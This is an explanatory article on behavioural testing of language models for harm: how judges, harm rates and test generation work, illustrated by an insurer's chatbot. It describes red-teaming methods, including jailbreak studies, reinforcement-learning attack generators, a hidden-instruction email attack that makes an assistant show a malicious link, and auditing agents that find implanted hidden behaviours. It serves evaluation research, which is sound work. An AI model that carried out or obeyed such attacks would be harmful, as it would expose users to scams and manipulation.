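# Behavioural testing of language models for harmful outputs: what the method can and cannot establish

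## What behavioural testing is and what it is asked to show

Behavioural testing of a language model means giving it inputs, collecting its outputs and scoring them against a rule, without looking inside the model. When the rule concerns harm, testers mostly choose inputs that might draw out a harmful answer, and they take the scores as evidence of how the model will behave once people use it. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model, and regulators have begun to rely on the results, as Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Language models now write many of the test inputs and grade many of the answers.

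The term comes from software engineering, where behavioural or "black-box" testing means checking what a program does with its inputs without examining how it works. A tester can therefore examine a model whose inner workings its owner keeps private, and can put the same questions to models that have little in common. However, the tester learns only about inputs that somebody thought to try.

### The parts of a test

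Suppose a health insurer offers its members a chatbot. A tester types, "My chest has felt tight since this morning. Can it wait until Monday?" The tester has decided beforehand that an answer is harmful if it tells the person to wait or fails to urge prompt medical help.

The question is the input. Whoever or whatever wrote it is the test generator, which might be a person, a template with blanks to fill, or another language model. The chatbot is the target model and its reply is the output. The judge is the person or model that applies the rule and decides whether the output counts as harmful. The score comes from adding up the judge's verdicts: if the tester sends 200 versions of the question and the judge marks 3 replies as harmful, the score is 1.5%. (These numbers are invented, but they will do for the rest of the section.)

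Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the same arrangement in symbols. A target system L receives a prompt P and returns a response R = L(P; φ), and a judge J maps the prompt and response together to 1 or 0. φ is the configuration, which includes the developer's standing instructions to the model (the "system prompt") and how random its word choice is. The configuration is easy to overlook, but it matters because the same network may answer the chest-pain question differently under different instructions. The judge needs the prompt as well as the response because "yes, that can wait" is a fine answer about a dental cleaning but a harmful one about chest pain.

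Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the judge, J, from the oracle criteria, s, which give the verdict that the tester would want if a perfect adjudicator were available. Testers want to know about s but have only J. A crude judge that searched for the word "emergency" would pass the reply "this doesn't sound like an emergency", which is the reply the test is meant to catch. Software engineers know this difficulty well. Checking the output of a program that sorts numbers is trivial, but Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* that checking free text requires interpretation, because a customer-service reply can fail by being rude though accurate, or wrong though polite.

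Such tests produce two kinds of number. The attack success rate is the share of test goals for which the judge recorded a harmful output, given a stated number of attempts. The harm rate is the probability that an output is harmful, for a stated population of inputs, configuration and scoring rule. Kaur stresses that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, because changing how answers are elicited or scored changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

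### From checklists to auditing agents

The modern version of the method for language systems dates from about 2020. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that applied the software engineers' approach to programs that process text. It fills templates to produce many simple sentences. On sentences with a negation, such as "I didn't love the food", one commercial program for detecting positive and negative sentiment failed 76.4% of the time, although models for this task appeared about as accurate as people on standard benchmarks. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested for harmful text. They had five language models continue 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages and scored the continuations with a commercial toxicity classifier. Given 25 tries at each opening that the classifier rated non-toxic, the models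 produced at least one toxic continuation for between 44% and 60% of these openings, depending on the model. The chance for any single continuation was lower, which is one reason to ask how many attempts a percentage is based on.

By 2022 the emphasis had moved towards attacking models. Anthropic, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), released 38,961 attacks for other researchers to study. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot. A classifier judged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive. Auditing agents followed from 2025. These are language models that hold whole conversations with the target and change course as they go. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers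 had implanted in test models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) made a tool of this kind public. An auditor model works from a short written instruction, talks to the target, and passes the transcript to a judge model. In the pilot run, 5 auditors working through 111 instructions produced 555 transcripts for each target, and 5 judges scored each transcript, giving 2,775 sets of scores. Anthropic also built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, to compare auditing agents.

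### Benchmarks, red teaming and automated campaigns

People use "testing" for at least three activities that produce rather different evidence.

A benchmark is a fixed list of inputs with a fixed way of scoring. Every model is tested on the same list, so a laboratory can repeat the test next year or on a competitor's model. Most benchmarks don't concern harm. Hudson and colleagues found that 74 of the 76 in one popular collection measured whether answers were correct. Those that do concern harm cover whatever harms their compilers had in mind. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's testing team, make this their main criticism in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). To find out whether a persuasive model could run a telephone scam, they wrote a prompt that got the model to attempt the task, connected the model to speech software, and built the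 scam from end to end.

That exercise was red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that produce harmful outputs. The term goes back to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. A red teamer adapts to the chatbot's answers. If the insurer's chatbot answers the chest-pain question sensibly, she might add that her doctor cleared her heart last month, or that she only wants reassurance, and see whether the advice changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues also play ordinary users who run into failures by accident.

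How much of this counts as red teaming is unsettled. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) traces OpenAI's use of outside testers to the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and quotes a 2023 US executive order that defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI ...". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that definition strikingly vague. They examined six exercises and the research literature, and found no agreement on scope, structure or the criteria for success. Some teams were made up of subject experts, others of crowdworkers or language models. Some testers with limited time kept returning to one area of risk because they could easily get harmful outputs there. This is a sensible way to find failures quickly, but it gives a poor estimate of how common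 they are.

In an automated test campaign, software generates the inputs, sends them and scores the replies, often by the hundred thousand. It can resemble either of the other activities. The half-million questions that Perez and colleagues first generated were in effect a very long list. A Petri auditor, by contrast, reacts to each reply and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Microsoft's team works in between, with human operators using an automation toolkit called PyRIT.

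How to count trials depends on whether the prompts come from a list or an adaptive search. On a benchmark, each prompt is roughly one trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the previous reply, has run only one trial, and that an independent repetition means starting again with a different operator or random seed. Readers can therefore conclude little from a report that "10,000 adversarial prompts" failed to break a model unless they know which of the two methods produced the prompts.

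### Model, product and deployment

It also matters what the tester is connected to. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025) distinguishes the model, which is the trained neural network, from the product, which is an application built on it for a purpose. The paper uses "system" for the product together with its monitoring, staff, users and surroundings, and illustrates the surroundings with a university student using an educational app. Bullwinkel and colleagues use "system" for copilots and apps, which are products in this scheme, so "deployment" is a less confusing name for the broadest level.

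In this case, the model is a neural network that the insurer probably rents from an AI company. The product adds standing instructions, a tool that looks up clinic opening hours, and perhaps a filter on outgoing messages. The deployment adds the circumstances of use, such as a 58-year-old member who lives an hour from the nearest hospital and is using the product at eleven on a Saturday night, and a nurse line that the insurer may or may not staff at weekends.

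A failure can appear in one of these and not in another. The filter might catch bad advice that the bare model gives. The clinic tool might cause trouble that the bare model never would, by reporting that the next appointment is on Monday. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attack on an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant, which has difficulty distinguishing its instructions from the text it reads, shows the user a malicious link. Typing questions into the model would not reveal this failure, because the attack arrives by email. They also note that the same model poses far greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

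Wang and colleagues conclude that testers should test against the safety requirements of particular products. They cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested models and ignored the setting in which they would be used. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a still wider scope, in which testers examine the model and also seven stages in a system's life, from inception to retirement. The argument for testing a model outside any product is mostly about efficiency, because many products share one model. Wang and colleagues grant that a general attack on such a model can expose many of those products at once.

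### Four claims and three inferences

Test results turn up in support of at least four claims. For the insurer's chatbot they would be:

1. This failure can happen: the chatbot is able to tell someone with chest pain to wait.
2. It happens at this rate: about 1.5% of replies to such questions are harmful.
3. It is rarer than this bound: fewer than one reply in a thousand is harmful.
4. The deployed system will not harm people.

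Each claim needs more support than the one before it. The claims are easy to confuse, particularly after a clean result, which is a test run in which the judge marks no output as harmful. "We found no harmful outputs" describes one test run, but a hurried reader will take it for the fourth claim.

Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction with a medical example. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. These figures are an indisputable description of the patients in the trial. The claim that future patients will also do better is an inference from the trial to a wider population. The claim that the new treatment is superior is an evaluation, and it depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure when side effects and cost also matter. Similarly, "3 of 200" is a description, the claims about a rate and a bound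 are inferences, and the claim that nobody will come to harm is both an inference and an evaluation.

Some test developers state the limits of their results. Anthropic warns that Petri's overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the instructions are not designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. The scores are informative when used to compare models. Perez and colleagues say that a run without failures is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested, which is a much narrower finding than low risk in general.

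It takes three inferences to get from the insurer's 200 scored replies to a conclusion about the member with the tight chest. One is from the sample to a rate. This is mostly a statistical question of how much one can learn from 200 replies about the thousands that nobody scored. Kaur calls the requirement for this step statistical sufficiency.

The step from test inputs to real inputs depends on whether the tester's questions resemble what members type. According to Kaur, the test inputs should represent those in deployment, and good behaviour on them should carry over to new wordings and new kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts pictures as well as text. It usually refused typed illegal requests but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as words laid over an image. A text-only test would have made that model look much safer than it was.

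Kaur's three requirements concern the model's behaviour, so they do not cover the remaining step, from harmful text to harm. One member reads "it can wait until Monday", distrusts it and drives to the hospital anyway. Another gets a reply that the judge would pass, but stops reading after the first paragraph and misses the advice to seek help in the fourth.

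## Defining the harm and scoring the answers

The insurer's tester counted 3 harmful replies in 200. She first had to define "harmful", write relevant questions, and find a judge that could recognise harmful replies. If she got any of these wrong, she would still get a percentage, but it would measure something other than what she intended.

### From a concept to a number

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a framework for these steps from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things like democracy or the health of an economy. It has four levels. The background concept is the loose and often conflicting set of meanings that people attach to a word such as "unsafe". The systematised concept is the tester's chosen meaning, stated precisely. The measurement instrument consists of the prompts and the judge. The measurements are the results of running that instrument.

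For attacks on language models, they define the systematised level in three parts. The first is the oracle criteria, which the judge only approximates. The second is a distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests that matter and how often each comes up, which the tester can represent only with a finite list of prompts. The third is the conditions of the attack, such as whether the attacker can practise on the target model itself.

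Measurement validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Errors between any two levels can reduce it. Chouldechova and colleagues call an error between the concept and the definition a conceptual gap. Their example is a tester who defines an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A computer could apply this definition perfectly, but the result would be unrelated to safety. A more likely mistake is to use an American definition of toxic speech to test a search assistant in Britain.

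A test may not measure the harm as defined, because its prompts may miss the harm or its judge may depart from the oracle criteria. Using the same test everywhere doesn't prevent this. For example, a Canadian service needs one definition of toxic speech but separate tests in English and French.

Errors in the last step, running the test, are mostly software faults. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe several from their own work in *Auditing the Audit*. One of their programs extracted answers from the free text that Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote on a truthfulness benchmark. The program could read only 44% of the answers and recorded the rest as wrong, and nothing in the final score revealed this. While fixing another fault, they introduced a new one, which they found only by checking the raw probabilities behind each result. They audited two models on five benchmarks, which is enough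 to show that such faults occur but not how common they are.

### One sentence in two applications

Harm is hard to define because the same words can be harmful in one context and harmless in another. The sentence "Most people who claim for back pain are faking it" might do no harm in a news summary that quotes it from a politician's speech, but it could harm a member who reads it in a reply from an insurer's chatbot after asking how to claim for physiotherapy. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) lists six characteristics that the designer of a test should settle.

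The list begins with the definition of the harm. Rauh and colleagues use "harm" to mean the real effect on people that the score should approximate. For the insurer, this could be that a member feels insulted or that she abandons a valid claim. These effects need different measurements, and a label such as "toxicity" doesn't specify which effect to measure.

The next characteristic is the kind of harm. Representational harm means portraying people in a demeaning or unfair way because of their identity, as the sentence does with people who have chronic pain. Allocational harm means distributing money, opportunities or services unfairly, which happens if those members stop claiming. Rauh and colleagues add capability fairness, which means the chatbot should explain back-pain claims as accurately as claims for a broken wrist, unless something justifies the difference.

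They also separate instance harm, which a single output can cause, from distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. The sentence about faking is an example of instance harm. The harm would be distributional if the chatbot asked for extra paperwork slightly more often when the complaint was back pain. No single reply would look wrong, so a tester would have to compare many conversations to notice.

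The two applications differ mainly in context. In the news summary, the preceding text attributes the claim to a politician. The application itself also matters, because a summary reports what other people say while the chatbot speaks for the insurer. The social context includes local norms about illness and fraud, and raters from different backgrounds may disagree about those norms.

The fifth characteristic is who suffers the harm. The sentence is about people with back pain in both applications, but in the chat one of them is also the reader. The apparent author can suffer too, for instance if the summary attributes the words to a politician who never said them. Rauh and colleagues also allow for harm to society. The last characteristic is which demographic groups are affected and how the text identifies them. A search for identity terms would find none in this sentence, although the accusation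 particularly affects disabled people.

In 2022, Rauh and colleagues compared 17 benchmarks on these points. Only four dealt with instance harms, and none measured allocational harm directly. In all but three, the people at risk included those the text was about, whereas a member who asks the insurer about chest pain is at risk as a reader.

### The 160 "harmful" prompts

A good definition of harm is of little use if the test prompts don't match it. In 2024 Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, which reword a request or change a model's settings to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. They wrote 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even without a jailbreak, the attack success rate was 31% to 52%, depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories.

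Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the prompts. One in the "adult content" category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering either would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading. They then compared each of the ten prompts in the political category with the OpenAI policy probably in force when Chu's team did its work. That policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials targeted at specific demographics.

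Only one prompt, on how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly lead to a violation if the model answered it. Llama 3, the model whose replies Chu's team published as examples, refused. Seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly harmless to answer. Part of the problem is that most of the prompts begin with "Can you" or "Could you", so a model may treat them as questions about its abilities. When asked for "persuasive scripts" for phoning constituents, Llama 3 produced a greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and district. When asked for a candidate's policy proposals, it requested more information.

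Chu's team concluded that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. If only one prompt in ten, the one about undecided voters, clearly tests that prohibition, the figure is very weak evidence of whether the models obey it. A model that refused that prompt and answered the other nine would have a failure rate of 90% without clearly breaking the policy. A model that answered only that prompt would clearly break the policy, but its failure rate would be 10%.

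The classification is one team's interpretation, and a lawyer might classify some borderline cases differently, though it would take an unusual interpretation to reclassify the question about dating apps. Comparisons between categories are also weak because nobody had checked that the prompts in each were equally hard. A higher rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content prompts were milder.

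### Whose definition to use

The political prompts at least had a written policy behind them. Often there is none, and researchers disagree about what should fill the gap.

Wang and colleagues want tests tied to particular products, and would prioritise clear safety specifications over abstract social biases or ethical principles. In its summary of their paper, Scale AI says that "harmful" has no useful, widely shared definition, and that what is dangerous in a medical adviser could be acceptable in a writing tool. Scale grants that biased outputs matter but sees greater risk in systems that people can exploit to manipulate users, leak private information or commit fraud.

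Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, took a similar approach at Singapore's government technology agency. They observe that a maker of aerospace parts may not worry about hateful content but must worry about false technical information, while the reverse holds for the maker of a companion chatbot. For their own government chatbots they chose three categories: undesirable content, specialised advice, and political content, which could make the public service look partisan. They would not apply the medical-advice tests to a biology tutor, because it should discuss medicine.

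The main advantage of a specification is that a judge can apply it. For example, a judge can apply the rule "the chatbot must tell anyone who reports chest pain to seek urgent help", but not the rule "the chatbot must be fair".

Critics worry that red teaming overlooks some harms. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces red teaming through cybersecurity and argues that this history encouraged people to think of harm as something hostile actors impose, and to pay less attention to the everyday difficulties of diverse users. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that testers consider second-order effects, such as changes in users' behaviour or in the workforce, as well as the immediate output. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) calls for computer scientists to work with social scientists on the social arrangements around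 AI, including red teaming itself.

Who writes the specification affects which harms it covers. Goh and colleagues recommend consulting the legal, product, technical and compliance teams. This will catch many oversights, but all these teams work for the organisation deploying the chatbot. They don't include the member who gives up a valid claim, and her loss may even save the insurer money.

Scale's researchers have the better argument about the test itself, since nobody can say whether the judge is right without a specification. Their critics have a strong point about the earlier stage of deciding what to specify. A tester can accept both arguments by starting with a broad list of possible harms and turning as many as possible into rules. Some harms can't be turned into rules, because a rule about single replies can't capture a distributional harm, and a change in the workforce doesn't appear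 in any transcript.

### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Many studies count refusals instead of defining harm. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies treat safety as refusal to comply with harmful prompts. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, make the same complaint about three recent benchmarks, AIR-Bench, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench.

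Counting refusals works tolerably for a request for help building a bomb, but badly for the member with the tight chest. The reply "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice" passes because it is a refusal, but it is harmful under the tester's rule because it doesn't urge prompt medical help. The reply "Call an ambulance now" does urge prompt help, but it fails because it gives medical advice instead of refusing.

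Goh and colleagues defend refusal as a practical and conservative proxy. Their example is a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. The company may want it to decline for liability reasons, even if it could answer safely and empathetically, and a general safety classifier wouldn't flag such an answer. This is a fair reason to check for refusals, but only because the company's specification requires them. Refusing protects the company, but it may not protect the person who wrote the message.

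Scoring answers by whether the model refused can give very different results from judging whether they are safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 English queries about regulated advice and automated decisions, such as hiring and credit scores. It refused almost none of them, so a test that passed only refusals would have failed nearly every answer. Of the six language models that judged the answers, only Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of them unsafe.

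Refusals are also hard to detect with simple methods. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested a detector that looks for set phrases. The detector labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe, missing most of the unsafe ones, and also missed most softly worded refusals. The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

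### What judge errors do to a rate

A judge can miss a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags.

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and that the judge flags 90% of harmful replies (a TPR of 0.90) and 2% of harmless ones (an FPR of 0.02). Among 10,000 replies, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless replies. The tester therefore sees 288 flags, of which 69% are false. The observed rate of harm is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

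The general formula, which Chouldechova and colleagues give for tests with one reply per prompt and uniform error rates, is:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

When harm is rare, almost every reply is harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce many false positives. This judge would label about 2% of a chatbot's replies harmful even if none of them were.

If the tester knows both error rates, she can solve for the true rate:

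true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the correct rate, but the result is very sensitive to the FPR. If the real FPR is 0.015, the same observed rate implies a true rate of 1.6%, and if it is 0.025, the true rate is 0.4%. To estimate the FPR to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 3,000 harmless replies. The TPR matters less in this case, since lowering it to 0.80 changes the result only to 1.1%.

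A less labour-intensive correction is to have people check only the flagged replies, then multiply the observed rate by the share of flags that are correct. This gives 0.9% in the example. It removes the false flags but cannot account for the ten harmful replies that the judge missed.

A judge's errors can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine systems A and B, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On average, A scores 0.46 and B scores 0.60. To produce these scores, the judge must flag 76% of A's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for B. B looks considerably more dangerous only because the judge is more likely to flag its replies. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this, because the accuracy is the same for both systems.

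Researchers who attacked Claude 2.1 found that their judges often misclassified its safe replies as harmful because of the distinctive way it phrased them, a problem that was rare with other models. The method of attack can also cause judging errors. Some attacks add gibberish to a prompt, and the model may reply with invented nonsense that the judge counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each target model and each method of attack.

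### How reliable model judges are

Most studies check a judge by having people label some of the same replies. These studies often report Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Two raters who each pass 95% of replies at random will agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa will be 0.

Agreement between judges and human annotators varies widely across papers. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* found close agreement with one annotator. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that accept audio, and *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that accept sound and pictures, also found good agreement. Agreement was lower in *IndicSafe* (2026), where 18 bilingual annotators checked answers in South Asian languages. It was much lower in *MHSafeEval* (2026), where two experts read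 conversations between a client and a counsellor.

| Study | Material | Replies or dialogues that people labelled | Kappa between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | English, Chinese and mixed-language answers | 185 | 0.86 |
| *SARSteer* | Answers from audio-language models | 500 | 0.81 |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | Answers from audio-visual models; majority vote of five judges | 500 | 0.78 |
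| *IndicSafe* | Answers in South Asian languages | 3,000 | 0.64 |
| *MHSafeEval* | Counselling dialogues | 100 | 0.33 to 0.39 |

Kappa depends partly on the mix of harmful and harmless replies in the sample, so small differences in this table mean little. The counselling result should still concern anyone testing a health chatbot, especially since the raw agreement was fairly high, at 78% to 87%.

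A judge can have a good kappa and still have a false positive rate too high to estimate rare harm. In *SARSteer*, people labelled 186 replies unsafe and 314 safe. The judge flagged 183 of the unsafe replies and 43 of the safe ones, giving a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 14%. If those rates carried over to a chatbot with a true harm rate of 1%, the judge would report a harm rate of about 14.5%.

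*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge had a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% on 270 replies. These figures understate the judge's errors because they are shares of all 270 replies, not of the harmless and harmful ones respectively. Working back from the paper's other figures, the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless replies and missed about 13% of the harmful ones. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds. That holds for its sample, in which people judged about 70% of the replies harmful, but with these error rates the judge would overstate any true rate below about one half.

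*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, to four open models using five attack methods, then compared the verdicts of four published judges with 6,642 human labels. The judges' average accuracy was barely better than guessing (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). On some requests the judges were almost unanimous and wrong, so agreement among them did not guarantee a correct verdict. In one comparison, the attack that had looked most effective became the least effective after the researchers corrected for answers wrongly flagged as harmful. That attack tried each request up to 10,000 times, which gave the judge many chances to err.

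Part of the gap between this study and the table comes from how the replies were selected. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that judges handle easily. The accuracy figures therefore apply only to the harder replies and shouldn't be used in the formula above. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) harmful. They counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't have worked, so a tester who counted only usable instructions as harmful would have found fewer.

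Vishnubhotla and colleagues, working for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, asked instead whether judges agree with one another. They had no human labels, so they could measure consistency but not accuracy. Six models judged the 300 English answers about advice and automated decisions, 56 answers to queries about violence and other overt harms, and translations into five languages. The judges' raw agreement on whether an English answer was safe was 92% for the overt harms and 74% for advice and decisions. After a correction for chance similar to kappa, agreement was 0.60 and −0.04, so on advice and decisions the judges agreed no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained its many "unsafe" verdicts by saying that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. This is a disagreement about what counts as unsafe, which judges wouldn't resolve by reading the answers more accurately.

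Judges also respond to features unrelated to harm. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges that agree more with people are not necessarily harder to sway with superficial changes. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which cites that work, starting a reply with an apology could shift a judge's preference by up to 98%. So a tester who has checked a judge on one chatbot should check it again when the chatbot's style changes.

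Goh and colleagues' general advice is to "evaluate the evaluator", ideally against human labels. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes (2026), each institute had people review the replies and the judge's verdicts in its own languages. The insurer's reviewers should check replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read through one judge's verdicts and found it better at identifying appropriate content than at detecting omissions, and omitting a single sentence can make a reply about chest pain harmful.

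## Generating the tests

Even a perfect judge can score only the replies to questions the chatbot is asked. The insurer's tester could write 200 questions about chest pain by hand, fill in a template, ask a language model for 200,000, or use an agent that holds whole conversations with the chatbot. Automating more of this work gives her more tests for less of her time, but it also changes which failures she is likely to find.

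### Templates and expert-written cases

Testers using CheckList, a 2020 tool by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language programs, fill in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and the columns are three kinds of test adapted from software engineering.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known right answers. An invariance test changes an irrelevant detail of the input and checks that the output stays the same. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one place name for another in tweets about airlines, Google's program for rating sentiment failed 20.8% of the time. A directional test makes a relevant change and checks that the output changes in the expected direction. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive, but Google's program rated 34.6% of the altered tweets clearly more positive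 than the originals.

Invariance and directional tests suit chatbots because nobody has to write the ideal reply. The insurer's tester can send the same chest-pain question under the names Margaret and Mohammed, then compare how urgently the chatbot answers. With enough pairs, she might find a distributional harm.

Testers use templates to produce test sentences in large numbers. A template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", with 4 negations, 5 verbs and 10 things, gives 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 sentences. The tester learns less from these than from 200 unrelated sentences, since a model that mishandles one will probably mishandle many of the others.

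Expert writers can also isolate a single behaviour with a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" are different questions. Ribeiro and colleagues gave pairs like this to BERT and RoBERTa, two models that had surpassed human accuracy on a benchmark for spotting duplicate questions. BERT wrongly called them duplicates 98% of the time and RoBERTa 34%. Because only one word changes within each pair, there is little doubt about what the models got wrong.

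The insurer's tester could pair "My chest has felt tight since this morning" with "My new shoes have felt tight since this morning". A chatbot that tells everyone to call an ambulance would pass any number of chest-pain questions but fail the one about shoes.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to programs that detect hate speech. They chose 29 functions to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups, and had annotators check the test cases. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the simplest kind of contrast, in which a program should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". It is harder to tell a hateful post from one that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

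Test cases don't always translate into other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits the tests on reclaimed slurs and on slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of the languages had no direct equivalent. The spelling tests also had to be reworked for Arabic and Mandarin.

Hand-written tests are easy to interpret but cover only what their writers thought of. The commercial sentiment programs correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the programs were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Templates also can't follow up on a reply, and their sentences rarely read like messages from a worried member.

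### Tests written by a language model

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to write test questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive text, judged the replies. The researchers tried four ways of generating questions.

The first method was plain sampling. The researchers gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, let it continue the list, and repeated this until they had half a million distinct questions. These questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time.

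The second method, few-shot generation, added five of the earlier questions to the list as examples. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one with r = 0.1. Few-shot generation raised the share of offensive replies with little loss of variety.

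Perez and colleagues also used supervised learning to train the generator, Gopher, on the sampled questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass through these questions so that it wouldn't memorise a few of them. The trained generator drew offensive replies about as often as few-shot generation did, but its questions were less varied.

The last method, reinforcement learning, gave each question a reward that increased with r and trained the generator to write questions with higher rewards. A penalty discouraged large changes from the original generator. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. However, the questions were repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

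The model-written questions exposed problems that people had missed. Perez and colleagues compared them with questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. Offensive questions made up 36% of the human set, compared with 2.3% of the sampled questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Human attackers tended to provoke the chatbot, whereas the model more often found innocent questions that drew offensive replies. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

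The generator was also easy to redirect. Perez and colleagues changed the heading to ask for questions about a person's phone number, and 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one. Some were real helpline numbers given in the wrong context, and a few appeared to be private mobile numbers. A person testing by hand for an afternoon would be unlikely to ask 100,000 such questions.

The generator has blind spots because it produces more tests on topics that are common in its training data. Perez and colleagues used a generator, target and judge from the same family of models, so all three may have shared some of these blind spots. The generator can also interpret instructions too loosely. When they had it list groups of people, to see which ones the chatbot insulted most, the list included "people who like brunch" and "Gnomes". They recommended that people review any findings the method produced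 about bias.

In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment with much smaller public models. GPT-2 Large wrote the questions and BlenderBot, an open chatbot, answered them. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how many short runs of words each question shares with others from the same generator, so a higher score means less variety.

| How GPT-2 generated the questions | Self-BLEU | Offensive replies |
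|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 37.00 | 1.67% |
| Few-shot | 39.48 | 14.7% |
| Supervised, on sampled questions | 45.02 | 3.71% |
| Supervised, on few-shot questions | 50.96 | 42.05% |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from sampled questions | 38.81 | 4.15% |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from few-shot questions | 59.48 | 68.91% |

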